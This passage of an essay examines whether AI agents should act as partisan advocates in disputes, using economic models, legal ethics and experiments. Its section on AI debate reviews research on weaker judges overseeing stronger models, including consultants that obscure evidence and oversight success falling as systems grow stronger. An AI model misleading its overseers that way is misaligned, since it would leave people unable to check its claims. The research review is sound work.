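Most disputes AI agents are likely to handle, such as those over refunds and contract terms, would be civil matters. A buyer in a dispute with a seller does not need protection from the government, so her agent's partisanship has to be justified mainly by its effect on how often arbitrators get the facts right. The argument from rights could better justify the partisanship of an agent that helps its user appeal a tax bill, because there the user's opponent is the government.

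### What a judge can learn from interested parties

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a judge can learn the truth from parties who each want a particular decision. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but not forge it.

The simplest case has one interested party. Suppose the right refund depends on how badly the cooling system leaked at the time of the sale, and may be $0, $500, $1,500 or $2,500. The arbitrator knows that the seller has the service records and wants to pay as little as possible.

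1. If the right refund is $0, the seller shows the records, because no other outcome could be better for him.
2. The arbitrator can therefore infer that a silent seller owes at least $500. A seller who owes exactly $500 shows the records so that the arbitrator won't suspect anything worse.
3. Silence now means at least $1,500, so a seller who owes exactly $1,500 shows the records too.
4. Only a seller who owes $2,500 gains nothing by speaking, so the arbitrator can interpret his silence correctly.

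A judge who is suspicious enough can thus learn the truth from a single self-interested party. But this reasoning fails if the seller might have lost the records, because an innocent seller could then be silent too.

Opposed parties make the judge's job easier. Suppose the arbitrator is naive, meaning he takes the evidence he sees at face value, but the buyer's agent has the records too. If the arbitrator is about to award less than the right refund, the buyer's agent will produce the records, and if he is about to award more, the seller's agent will. Only the right refund gives neither agent a reason to object. Milgrom and Roberts showed that this works whenever, for each wrong decision, at least one party would prefer the right one and can prove the facts.

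This requirement is hard to meet. In the original sale, only the owner had the service records, and the buyer's agent didn't ask for them. Opposed interests will not bring out a fact that only one side knows and wants to hide. That takes a suspicious judge or rules that require disclosure.

Later models differ on how much better advocates are than a judge who investigates. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, assumes that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties and still finds it strictly better to let the parties make their cases. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which the arbitrator can place on the party better able to prove a point, deciding against that party if it fails.

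Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither system is always better. In their model, an adversarial judge works from the most favourable piece of evidence each side can produce, while a neutral investigator averages a sample. Suppose ten mechanics estimate the value of a disputed car. If their estimates are spread evenly between two limits, the midpoint between the highest and the lowest tends to be closer to the truth than the average. If most of the estimates are close together and a few are far off, the average is better, because each advocate will pick one of those few.

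### Why two searchers may find more than one

Milgrom and Roberts took the evidence as given. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would make the effort to find it. They assumed that this effort is hard to observe, so whoever hires the investigators can reward them only according to the final decision.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why this is awkward for a single investigator. Evidence may exist for the buyer, the seller, both or neither. Searching for evidence for either side takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the searches turn up evidence for only one side, that side wins outright. If they turn up evidence for both sides or neither, the arbitrator splits the repair bill.

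Suppose first that each side has an advocate who earns a prize if that side wins outright. An advocate who searches wins when its own search succeeds and the other advocate's search fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of the time. A prize of about $4,170 is just enough to make searching worthwhile. On average, the two searches together cost $2,000 in prizes.

Now suppose one investigator has to do both searches and earns a prize whenever either side wins outright. Searching for one kind of evidence brings the prize 40 percent of the time. Searching for both raises this only to 48 percent, because the second search often turns up evidence that cancels out what the first one found. The prize must be $12,500 to make those 8 percentage points worth another $1,000 of effort, and the investigator then earns $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded at least half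 the time, no prize would be large enough to justify the second search.

This argument is weaker for AI investigators. A company can log every search an agent makes and can instruct it to look for both kinds of evidence without offering a reward. One neutral AI agent might therefore do the work of two human advocates. But a developer could recreate the problem by rewarding a model during training for each complaint it settles decisively, since the model might learn to stop searching at the first convincing piece of evidence.

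### Effort that cancels out

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that much of what litigants spend is wasted. In *Trials on Trial* (1980), he argued that in a typical lawsuit one side is in the wrong and spends its money trying to mislead the court, while the other spends much of its money countering those efforts. He preferred the inquisitorial system, where a larger share of the effort comes from a judge who is trying to get the answer right.

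In Tullock's own model of contests, such effort can cancel out. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total spending, except that a dollar counts three times as much for the side in the right. Each side then does best to spend $18,750 if the other does, and the side in the right wins 75 percent of the time. It would win just as often if each side spent $100, but either side would do worse by cutting back alone.

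Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* uses a model of this kind in which procedures range continuously from inquisitorial to adversarial, and total spending rises as they become more adversarial. Cheap AI advocates would not necessarily help. If they halved the cost of producing an argument, each side in the example would buy twice as many arguments, still spend $18,750 and win as often as before.

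The New Jersey pay disputes fit Tullock's account, since employers won about as often when both sides had lawyers as when neither did. But the contest model assumes that spending sways the judge without informing her, and how much is wasted depends on what the money buys. If some of the $18,750 pays for a mechanic to inspect the engine, the verdict may well become more accurate.

### Experiments on procedure

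The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested these ideas in the laboratory in the 1970s. In their first study, published in 1972 with E. Allan Lind, they concluded that adversarial presentation counteracts a judge's initial bias, as Fuller had claimed. Critics attacked the experiment's method so effectively that even Freedman, who agrees with Fuller, considers the study useless.

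A later study, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), looked at the advocates. It had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a case about a tavern fight. A man named Zemp had knocked down his friend Adams, who stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the question was whether Adams had acted in self-defense. The students spent points to obtain facts, with each further fact requiring more points, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The experimenters told half the students to serve a client, and these students would earn more if the client won. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also varied the share of facts that favoured the student's side, setting it at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

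When the facts were balanced or favoured their client, partisans searched no harder than neutral students. But when only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, so that they seemed to be losing, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students.

The students then chose what to show the judge. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues combined the students' presentations in pairs to see what would reach the judge.

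| Share of facts favouring one side | Two neutral attorneys | Two partisans | A partisan for that side and a neutral attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 25 percent | 36 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| 75 percent | 75 percent | 64 percent | 88 percent |

Two partisans made a one-sided case look closer than it was. Lind and colleagues saw some value in this, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative and a partisan will keep looking for others. But if the first facts are representative, the judge gets a distorted picture. Using two partisans also didn't give the judge more facts, since the pairs presented between 18 and 20 different facts under every procedure, with no reliable differences.

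The last column matters for efforts to make AI agents more impartial one at a time. A partisan attorney facing a neutral one tilted the evidence towards their own client, whatever the facts were. This supports the conditional claim, distinguished by Applbaum, that if some advocates are partisan, it is better for all of them to be. But when both attorneys were neutral, the judge saw the evidence as the attorneys had found it.

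The experimenters were surprised to find that partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan. Freedman takes this to mean that having an opponent encourages candour, but Lind and colleagues suggested that students who badly wanted to win may have mistaken unfavourable facts for favourable ones.

Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975) brought the experiments together. According to Diamond and Zeisel's review, it compared how the two procedures perform and how people perceive them. Participants tended to see the adversarial procedure as fairer, which is a reason to offer it but doesn't show that its verdicts are more accurate.

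In 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared how often the procedures brought a hidden fact to light. Questioning by a judge worked better when only the party who would suffer from the fact knew about it, but the adversarial procedure worked better when the opponent also had some information about it. This is roughly what one would expect from Milgrom and Roberts's model. A buyer's agent that has seen part of the service history can press for the rest, but one that has seen none of it doesn't know what to ask for.

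### The Philadelphia murder cases

Laboratory studies cannot show how much an advocate matters when the stakes are high, and in real courts clients and lawyers choose each other, so a lawyer with a good record may just have had easy cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012) avoided both problems in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* by studying murder cases in Philadelphia. From April 1993, the city sent every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to its public defenders. The other four went to private lawyers whom judges appointed, so chance largely determined which kind of lawyer a defendant got.

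In cases from 1994 to 2005, having a public defender cut the murder conviction rate by 19 percent, the probability of a life sentence by 62 percent, and expected time in prison by 24 percent. The total number of charges that ended in a guilty verdict did not change. When Anderson and Heaton reanalysed the cases with older methods that ignore random assignment, the differences looked much smaller, so earlier studies may have underestimated how much lawyers matter.

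The two groups should have contained about the same share of guilty people, so such a large gap in convictions implies that many outcomes in at least one group were wrong. The figures do not show whether the appointed lawyers failed innocent clients or the public defenders won too much for guilty ones. In either case, the court did not correct for the difference in the quality of the lawyers.

The public defenders had better resources as well as more experience. They worked in pairs with at least one investigator, and they had some money of their own for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for that money. A company could presumably narrow this kind of gap between AI agents by giving both sides the same model, but the side with more data and computing time would still have an advantage.

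### What the defense requires

The models and experiments suggest six conditions for partisan advocacy to lead reliably to just decisions.

**The judge must be competent and neutral.** Even the naive arbitrator in Milgrom and Roberts's model had to understand the evidence and follow it. An arbitrator employed by a marketplace that earns commission from sellers has a reason not to follow it. Even a neutral judge can make more than one kind of error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies people checking a model's claims, distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

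Opposing sides need comparable means to present their cases, a condition called equality of arms. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at lower social cost. They add that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls investigation spending. In an adversarial system, spending depends on each person's wealth, which can lead to large inequalities.

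**Verifiable evidence.** A clean service record proves little if the seller can forge it. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) study an intermediate case in which parties can misrepresent the evidence, but only at a cost. AI tools have made it cheap to fake an invoice or a photograph, so an arbitrator may have to obtain records directly from the garage.

**Candour and disclosure.** The students in Lind and colleagues' experiment suppressed nearly everything that hurt their clients. Suppression does less damage to the verdict if the opponent can find the same facts. The opponent is more likely to find them under rules that forbid lying and require each side to hand over relevant documents, particularly if the documents arrive early enough to investigate.

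**Every interest at stake needs an advocate.** In *The adversary system*, Wendel (2014) discusses two lawyers whose client, Wilson, told them he had committed a murder for which another man, Alton Logan, was serving a long sentence. The lawyers kept the secret, as their duty of confidentiality required. Logan was not a party to Wilson's case, so nobody in it had the job of speaking for him. Courts can bring in additional parties when they know who is affected. Freedman notes, for example, that the driver, the mechanic, the carmaker and the brake supplier can all take part in a lawsuit over failed brakes.

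**The decision must be binding.** If the loser can ignore the verdict, as the car dealer ignored his own chatbot's offer, good arguments achieve little, and the stronger party would do better to threaten than to argue.

Two AI agents haggling over a car usually have no judge, so the adversarial-system defense could apply to them only if they later take a complaint to arbitration.

### A calculation of wrong verdicts

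Suppose a dealer's agent and customers' agents argue 1,000 complaints before an arbitrator. The customer is in the right in 500 and the dealer in the other 500. Whoever is in the right could prove it with a genuine document, but their agent may fail to find it. If neither agent produces a document, the arbitrator has to follow some default rule.

| How often each side finds its document | Default rule | Customers who wrongly lose | Times the dealer wrongly loses | Wrong verdicts |
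|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90 percent | Coin toss | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Both 70 percent | Coin toss | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Dealer 90 percent, customer 50 percent | Coin toss | 125 | 25 | 150 |
| Dealer 90 percent, customer 50 percent | Customer loses | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Dealer 90 percent, customer 50 percent | Dealer loses | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With a coin toss, a strong agent facing a weak one produces 150 wrong verdicts, as many as two mediocre agents do, but customers suffer 125 of them. In this example, then, the number of errors depends on the agents' average skill, while equality of arms determines who bears them.

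The default rule makes an even bigger difference. Courts usually require the person who brings a claim to prove it, and under that rule customers here would lose 250 cases they deserved to win. If the dealer bears the burden instead, the number of wrong verdicts falls to 50, as low as if both sides had excellent agents. Shin identified this advantage. But the arbitrator must know which side has the weaker agent, and customers who learn of the rule may start to file false claims. The dealer would then be in the right more often, and would lose more cases because it lacked a document.

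### AI debate

Researchers have tested partisan advocacy with AI models. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model. They hoped it would help people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves.

In the ideal case, debate reduces a large dispute to a small one that the judge can check. Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices and the judge has time to look up only one. Each model states a total for the first half and a total for the second half. Since they disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge looks it up. Most arguments don't divide so neatly. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a persistent problem in which an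 honest debater may know a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step.

The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question the model. A buyer with no agent of her own is in much the same position as that judge when she talks to a seller's chatbot.

Debate did well in the early experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read, while a tool checked whether quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy and AI judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent when they answered without help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises this and two related experiments. In all three, judges did worse with a single consultant than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half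 the time. When both the consultant and the judge were people, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Answers about a hidden story are easy to check against the text, and judges have no prior opinion about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, on which many people had already made up their minds. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. This gives some support to Fuller's idea that hearing both sides makes people less attached to an early judgment. With debate, AI judges given personas that matched the human judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the humans.

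Accuracy after a debate does not show how much the debate helped, because a judge may have known the answer already. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore accounted for what judges believed beforehand. Debate helped people correct their mistakes, but when a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.25 to 48.75 percent.

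AI judges had mixed results, and in most settings they gained much less than people did. Before the adjustment for prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85 to 90.40 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent. Claude's decline narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. Newer models have replaced both, but an AI arbitrator that does well on its own could still do worse after hearing two advocates.

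Debate can nonetheless help when the judge is a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weaker model can grade a stronger one's answers more reliably after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing the answer alone. It also describes a 2025 study that compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a more capable system. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at any gap in ability, but in all four contests that chance fell as the other system grew stronger.

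The experiments with hidden stories satisfy most of the six conditions by design. The debaters are equally capable and defend opposite answers, and the judge has no stake in the result. These experiments test the defense's first premise, that advocacy works under good conditions. A marketplace that wants to rely on the second premise would have to run its own trials, with its own arbitrator and with agents as unequal as those its customers use.

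## Does a good institution excuse harmful acts done within it?

Suppose a marketplace has run such trials, and its arbitrators usually reach the right decision after hearing capable advocates on both sides. An advocate can still do things that would be wrong elsewhere, such as making an honest witness look like a liar. People who think the institution excuses such acts rely on role morality, the view that a role, such as lawyer or manager, can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong. The argument for loyal agents needs some version of this view to show that a good institution makes the acts done within it permissible.

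### The adversary system excuse

David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) is an influential attack on how lawyers use role morality. Luban attributes two principles to the American legal profession, partisanship and nonaccountability, which Ellmann examines in detail in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy* (1990). Partisanship requires a lawyer to do everything the rules allow to achieve the client's objectives. Nonaccountability means the lawyer is not legally, professionally or morally answerable for those objectives or the means of reaching them. Lawyers answer objections to the resulting harm by pointing to the value of the adversary system, a defense Luban calls the "adversary system excuse".

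He does not think such excuses always fail. As Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, explains, Luban accepts that a role can justify a harmful act if four claims hold:

1. The institution does moral good.
2. The institution's structure requires the role.
3. Certain duties are essential to the role.
4. Those duties require the act.

In Luban's example, a logistics officer for a famine charity needs trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him ordering a man's murder, and he tells her she will not get the trucks if the man is warned and escapes. If she keeps silent, she can say that her silence was necessary to get the trucks, that getting trucks is her job, and that the charity saves many innocent lives. An anthropologist in the same village who kept silent to protect a research project could make an argument of the same form, but it would fail because new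 anthropological knowledge does not outweigh a man's life.

An institution can excuse a harmful act done within it only through the good that the institution does. Luban's justification of the adversary system in civil cases is weak, resting on the trouble of replacing it, so it can excuse very little. Suppose partisan advocates help arbitrators decide 900 of 1,000 complaints correctly, neutral investigators would have decided 895 correctly, and each correct decision is worth $2,500. Partisanship then does $12,500 worth of good, or $12.50 per complaint. If neutral investigators would have decided only 600 correctly, it would do $750 worth of good per complaint. An advocate who gets an honest witness fired could hardly justify this by pointing to an average benefit of $12.50. Luban concludes that the adversary system "can excuse only slight moral wrongs" (quoted in Spaulding 2008, *The Rule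 of Law in Action*).

Wasserman notes that if replacing an institution would cause distrust and disruption, keeping it may have considerable moral value even when an alternative would work equally well.

His main objection is that even a strong justification for an institution may not extend to a single act. In the Lake Pleasant case, a man charged with murder told his lawyers about two other victims, teenagers whom the police still listed as missing. The lawyers kept the secret while the families went on hoping. Luban defends them because criminal defense depends on confidentiality. But their silence was not a means to an end like the logistics officer's, without which there would have been no trucks. If every defense lawyer revealed secrets whenever this seemed to do more good than harm, clients would stop confiding in them. One discreet tip to the police, however, would probably have changed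 nothing, so the legal system did not need these two lawyers to keep quiet, even though it needs the general practice of confidentiality.

### A truthful witness

Suppose a customer takes a dealer to arbitration over an overheated engine, and a mechanic testifies that he saw coolant dripping from the car on the day of the sale. The dealer has privately admitted to his lawyer that he saw it too. The mechanic has an old conviction for tax fraud, which the lawyer could use to suggest that the mechanic is lying for money.

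The first three claims are plausible here: arbitration is useful, this kind of arbitration needs advocates, and advocates have a duty to test the other side's evidence. The fourth claim, that this duty covers the lawyer's attack on the mechanic, is doubtful. Testing evidence helps an arbitrator because witnesses may be mistaken or dishonest, but this lawyer knows that the mechanic is neither, so the attack can only make a wrong verdict more likely. Even if the duty did cover the attack, the value of civil arbitration would do little to justify it, while the mechanic could lose his reputation and the customer could lose $2,500.

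Luban (2008) describes a real case of this kind in *The Inevitability of Conscience*. The Dalkon Shield, a faulty contraceptive device, sterilised thousands of women. When victims sued, defense lawyers questioned them in detail about their sex lives to make them drop their claims for fear of having to answer in open court. Luban points out that this tactic fails even by the standards of the adversary system, because one of the best arguments for that system is that an impartial judge or jury hears every argument, and they can't hear from people who have been frightened away.

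Criminal defense is different because most people think it wrong to imprison anyone whose guilt is not nearly certain. A lawyer who insists on that degree of proof therefore does nothing that needs an excuse. Wasserman makes this point about lawyers who believe their client is guilty because of the same evidence the jury hears. Such a lawyer may point out that an honest eyewitness was standing far away at dusk. Calling the witness a liar is harder to defend when the client has privately confirmed the witness's account.

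Luban's support for all-out advocacy in criminal cases has exceptions. According to Ellmann, Luban would restrain the defense of an accused rapist because he counts the woman who testifies among the powerless. He would also allow all-out advocacy in some civil cases, such as a refrigerator buyer's case against a large finance company. By the same reasoning, an AI agent for a lone buyer could fight harder than one for a car dealer. Ellmann finds Luban's principles ambiguous and in some respects unfair. It would also be difficult to tell an agent how powerful each party is.

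### Who decides what counts as serious?

Luban holds that a lawyer should presume that professional duties apply, but break them when they conflict with a serious moral obligation. Spaulding asks how serious the obligation must be, and in whose opinion. If a modest obligation is enough, lawyers will betray their clients so often that clients will stop trusting them with important decisions. If only a grave obligation is enough, Luban has changed very little, because lawyers may already turn away clients whose aims they find repugnant.

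Spaulding also thinks that lawyers seldom know enough to judge a client or a case. Facts that emerge later can overturn their opinion, and what they believe happened may differ greatly from what actually happened.

One of his examples, though, is a lawyer who did know, the American legal scholar Samuel Williston. Williston recalled winning a financial dispute in which one of the judge's stated reasons was a supposed fact that Williston knew to be false. He had the letter that disproved it in front of him, but the other side had never asked for it. He kept silent, feeling "somewhat uncomfortable" but sure that he was right. Spaulding replies that Williston overstated his duty. If Williston had reasonably expected the other side to ask for the letter or find it some other way, he could have argued that handing it over before the trial would serve his client.

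Luban admits that he has no formula for judging seriousness. He argues that the lawyer's own opinion has to count because the lawyer must decide what to do, and the only alternative to acting on one's own beliefs is acting on someone else's. Lawyers who know they might be wrong have a reason to think harder, but the client might be wrong too. Luban also suspects that most of these conflicts don't come from moral disagreement. An executive who approves the questions about sex lives probably knows how nasty they are and wants to win anyway.

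W. Bradley Wendel's *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) starts from politics rather than personal morality. It argues that people in a diverse society disagree about justice and use democratic lawmaking to settle what each person is entitled to. In his view, a lawyer who withholds a legal entitlement on moral grounds reopens a question the law has settled. Simon (2015), in *Authoritarian Legal Ethics*, calls the book the clearest expression of a trend toward authoritarianism and thinks Wendel fears anarchy more than an oppressive state. Wendel's argument is strongest where lawmakers have considered the question. It gives less support to an agent that renews a shopping reservation for hours, since the lack of a rule there may just mean that nobody expected this behavior.

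The philosopher Tim Dare defends the standard view of lawyers by narrowing it. He distinguishes "mere zeal", the vigorous pursuit of a client's legal rights, from "hyper-zeal", the pursuit of every advantage a lawyer can extract from the legal system. In his view, a lawyer's role requires mere zeal but does not permit hyper-zeal. An attack on an honest mechanic looks like hyper-zeal, because the dealer has no right to defeat a valid claim.

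### Renaming the act

Applbaum argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that redescribing an act in terms of a professional role does not remove the wrong. A lawyer might say, for example, that she only cross-examined the mechanic and did not slander him. A role can add a new description to an act, but the old description remains true and the victim's complaint remains valid.

Luban retells Applbaum's analogy of someone playing baseball on a vacant lot who hits a home run through a neighbour's window. The rules of baseball are self-contained and don't cover property damage, so within the game the hit is simply a home run, but the batter still has to pay for the window. Applbaum then imagines "acidball", which is baseball with an added rule that the rules of the game dissolve any ordinary duty to pay. Nobody can escape a debt to a neighbour by announcing a game of acidball, and Luban thinks lawyers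 who treat their professional rules as a separate moral world are attempting something similar.

The analogy works best for people who never agreed to play, such as the neighbour or the mechanic. The other player in a game may have consented to its rules, though Heath reports in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* that Applbaum doubts this too. A used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to lie about the car's defects, but this expectation is not consent, especially when the buyer has no good alternative. Similarly, a buyer who knows that sellers' agents keep quiet about leaks has not agreed to bear the cost of one.

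On Heath's reading, Applbaum thinks that much of what adversaries do is wrong considered by itself but may be permissible given the benefits of the whole institution. Even when those benefits outweigh the wrong, the person who gained from it may still owe the victim an apology or compensation, just as a batter who breaks a window owes the price of it. Nobody would owe the victim anything if the act were simply cross-examination or bargaining.

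### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath applies similar reasoning to business. Two petrol stations on the same street would both earn more if they kept their prices up, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. Society deliberately leaves them in this Prisoner's Dilemma because drivers pay less and prices reflect how scarce petrol is. If an owner refused to undercut his rival because he wouldn't want to be undercut himself, he would be applying everyday morality where it does harm. Heath therefore thinks competition releases people from some everyday duties.

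A good institution does not release its participants from all duties, because only some ways of competing do any good. In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its food production, an epidemic of lead poisoning swept the country. Investigators found that manufacturers had been grinding up old paint, much of it containing lead, and adding it to paprika to improve the colour. The practice was so widespread that officials had all paprika removed from shops and destroyed. Buyers could not tell which paprika contained paint, so firms that cheated had an advantage, and their rivals came under pressure to cheat too.

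Heath's central rule is that firms must not exploit market failures, the conditions that stop markets from being efficient. These include externalities, market power, and cases in which one side knows something important that the other does not. The rule applies even to conduct the law doesn't address, because the law is imprecise and some abuses are too costly to regulate. For example, a food company might truthfully print "now fat free" on a product that never contained fat. Heath considers this unethical because it works only by exploiting what customers don't know.

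Heath adds that firms should obey rules that nobody enforces, not exploit loopholes, and not lobby against laws that would correct a market failure. Nor should they copy a rival's dirty tactics. A rival's misconduct may excuse a firm that copies it, but it does not make the conduct right. Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from meeting all these demands in the near future.

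An agent could follow these rules and remain loyal. Heath asks competitors only to choose methods consistent with the purpose of the market, not to aim at the common good. An agent may bargain hard for its principal, but it may not stay silent about the leaking cooling system, even where the law allows silence. It also may not keep renewing a reservation it does not intend to use, because doing so harms other shoppers.

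Bluffing about a principal's limit is harder to classify. Heath permits hard bargaining and forbids deception, and a bluff is both. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that keeping such limits hidden from the other side makes some worthwhile sales fall through. A strict reading of Heath's rule would forbid much of ordinary negotiation.

The rule also needs exceptions. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein, 2016) gives the example of a new firm entering an industry where weak competition has inflated prices. The firm profits from this market failure by charging a little less than its competitors, and in doing so helps to correct it.

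### Do the rules fit imperfect markets?

Heath derives his rules from the conditions for a perfectly efficient market, which no real market meets. Steinberg (2017) objects in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that fixing one market failure may not help while others remain (the theory of the second best), so Heath's approach gives no substantive ethical guidance. Endörfer and Larue (2022) report in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Jeffrey Moriarty has made a similar objection, holding that the approach may apply under ideal conditions but has no implications for the real world.

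For example, perfect markets require everyone to be well informed, but making traders reveal everything they know can prevent efficient trades. Suppose a dealer pays an expert $200 per car to find vintage cars that their owners undervalue. If he had to tell each owner what he had learned before making an offer, he could not recover the $200, so he would stop looking. The cars would then stay with people who value them less than his customers do.

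Endörfer and Larue think Heath faces a dilemma. If traders must make only the deals that a perfect market would produce, they need information that nobody in a real market has. Heath's fallback standard, that each deal should at least benefit both parties, is too weak, because even a cartel's customers gain from what they buy, or they would not buy it.

Endörfer and Larue also argue that Heath's approach would permit serious harm in a perfect market. In their example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves, while her competitor Bob, who grows blue apples, prospers. No market failure has occurred, so Heath's rules do not forbid this outcome. Endörfer and Larue would require deals to benefit both parties. They also hold that traders should not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, or exploit market failures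 where this will foreseeably cause significant harm.

These objections weaken the general derivation of Heath's rules more than they weaken judgments about particular cases. Even without a theory of the whole economy, we can see that silence about the leak hurts the buyer far more than it helps the owner. The rules help identify possible harms, but someone still has to estimate how large those harms are.

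### Duties that agents inherit

Heath's rules are meant for managers, who run companies on behalf of shareholders. Von Kriegstein asks why the rules should bind managers, whose job is to help the company succeed, not to look after the efficiency of the economy. Similarly, someone may organise a football tournament to entertain spectators, but the players have to try to win, and the game would probably be duller if they tried to entertain instead.

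He answers that the duties belong to the shareholders, because they are the ones pursuing their own interests through the market. Managers inherit the duties by acting for them. He relies on the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster's principle that people may not hire someone to do what it would be wrong for them to do themselves. Otherwise anyone could escape a duty by hiring an agent, as people in Applbaum's imaginary Roland think they have done.

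Goodpaster holds that managers inherit the duties of everyday life from shareholders. Heath rejects this view, arguing that competition suspends some of those duties. Von Kriegstein combines the two positions: managers inherit their duties from shareholders, but these are the duties of people competing in a market, as Heath describes them.

The argument also applies to AI agents. If it would be wrong for the owner to hide the leak, it is wrong for him to have an agent hide it. On von Kriegstein's account, a loyal agent serves only a principal's legitimate interests and avoids morally compromising the principal, so the agent does not betray the owner by disclosing the leak. A developer therefore could not defend a deceptive agent by saying loyalty required the deception.

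Von Kriegstein also considers the reverse case, in which people may do something themselves but may not hire an agent to do it. He finds this generally implausible, but allows an exception where using an agent would turn a permissible harm into an impermissible one. He sees no reason to think the exception applies to managers, but it may often apply to software. A shopper who renews one reservation by hand while making up her mind does little harm, but an agent can renew ten of them for hours with almost no effort from her.

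### When the role-holder is software

A lawyer decides how to treat one witness at a time, while a developer decides in advance how an agent will treat witnesses in what may be millions of cases. The developer's decision largely creates the practice, which changes Wasserman's objection to Luban that a single act hardly affects the practice it belongs to. A developer cannot dismiss one breach of confidence as negligible, because the same code would produce the same breach in every similar case. Nor can the developer defend a harmful act by appealing to a rule that someone else made.

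The developer therefore has to compare whole rules, and Martin (2012), in *Rivalité et marchés*, offers a suitable test. Martin holds that people in a rivalry may pursue their own aims at each other's expense if this produces social benefits that would otherwise be impossible and does not cause too much harm. An adversarial arrangement must be both acceptable in itself and better than the alternatives. The permission applies only within the contest, so an agent allowed to bluff a car dealer is still not allowed to bluff its own user.

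Suppose a developer's agents sell a million used cars a year for their owners, and 3 percent of the cars have the leaking cooling system. A leak costs $300 to fix if the buyer knows about it and $2,500 if she does not. The developer can have the agents keep silent about known leaks or disclose them, which lowers the price of those cars by $300. The table shows how much each group would gain or lose per year if the agents kept silent instead of disclosing.

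| | Buyers do not suspect silence | Buyers expect silence and pay $75 less for every car |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of leaking cars | Gain $9 million | Gain $6.75 million |
| Owners of sound cars | No change | Lose $72.75 million |
| Buyers | Lose $75 million | No change on average |
| **Everyone together** | **Lose $66 million** | **Lose $66 million** |

The $75 is a buyer's average loss from undisclosed leaks, 3 percent of $2,500. Once buyers expect agents to keep quiet about leaks, the developer's own customers bear the cost of the agents' loyalty. An owner who did not yet know whether her car leaked would be $66 better off on average with an agent that disclosed leaks. Parfit's point about loyalty applies again, but here one company can solve the problem by changing its code.

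The solution works only if buyers can tell which agents disclose. If they can't, disclosure lowers the price of leaking cars without raising the price of sound ones. An owner who already knows about a leak will also look for an agent that keeps quiet. Building agents to obey the law would not help where the law permits silence.

### Writing the code

Spaulding complained that Luban offered an architect's sketch where lawyers needed an engineer's specifications. A developer has to supply something closer to specifications, because only the model will be there to interpret the sketch in each case. A precise rule, such as "disclose any known fault that would cost the buyer more than $500", is easy to test, but a seller can evade it by describing a $2,500 problem as a $450 one. A broader instruction to avoid serious harm to others relies on the model's judgment, which may repeat the same mistake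 many times.

No code of conduct is likely to cover everything. Luban cites the philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that people need rules for responding to those who break rules, then rules for responding to those who respond badly, and so on without end. Agents will face the same problem as soon as they deal with agents that cheat. For example, an instruction to tell the truth does not settle what an honest agent should do when its counterpart has just lied about having another bidder.

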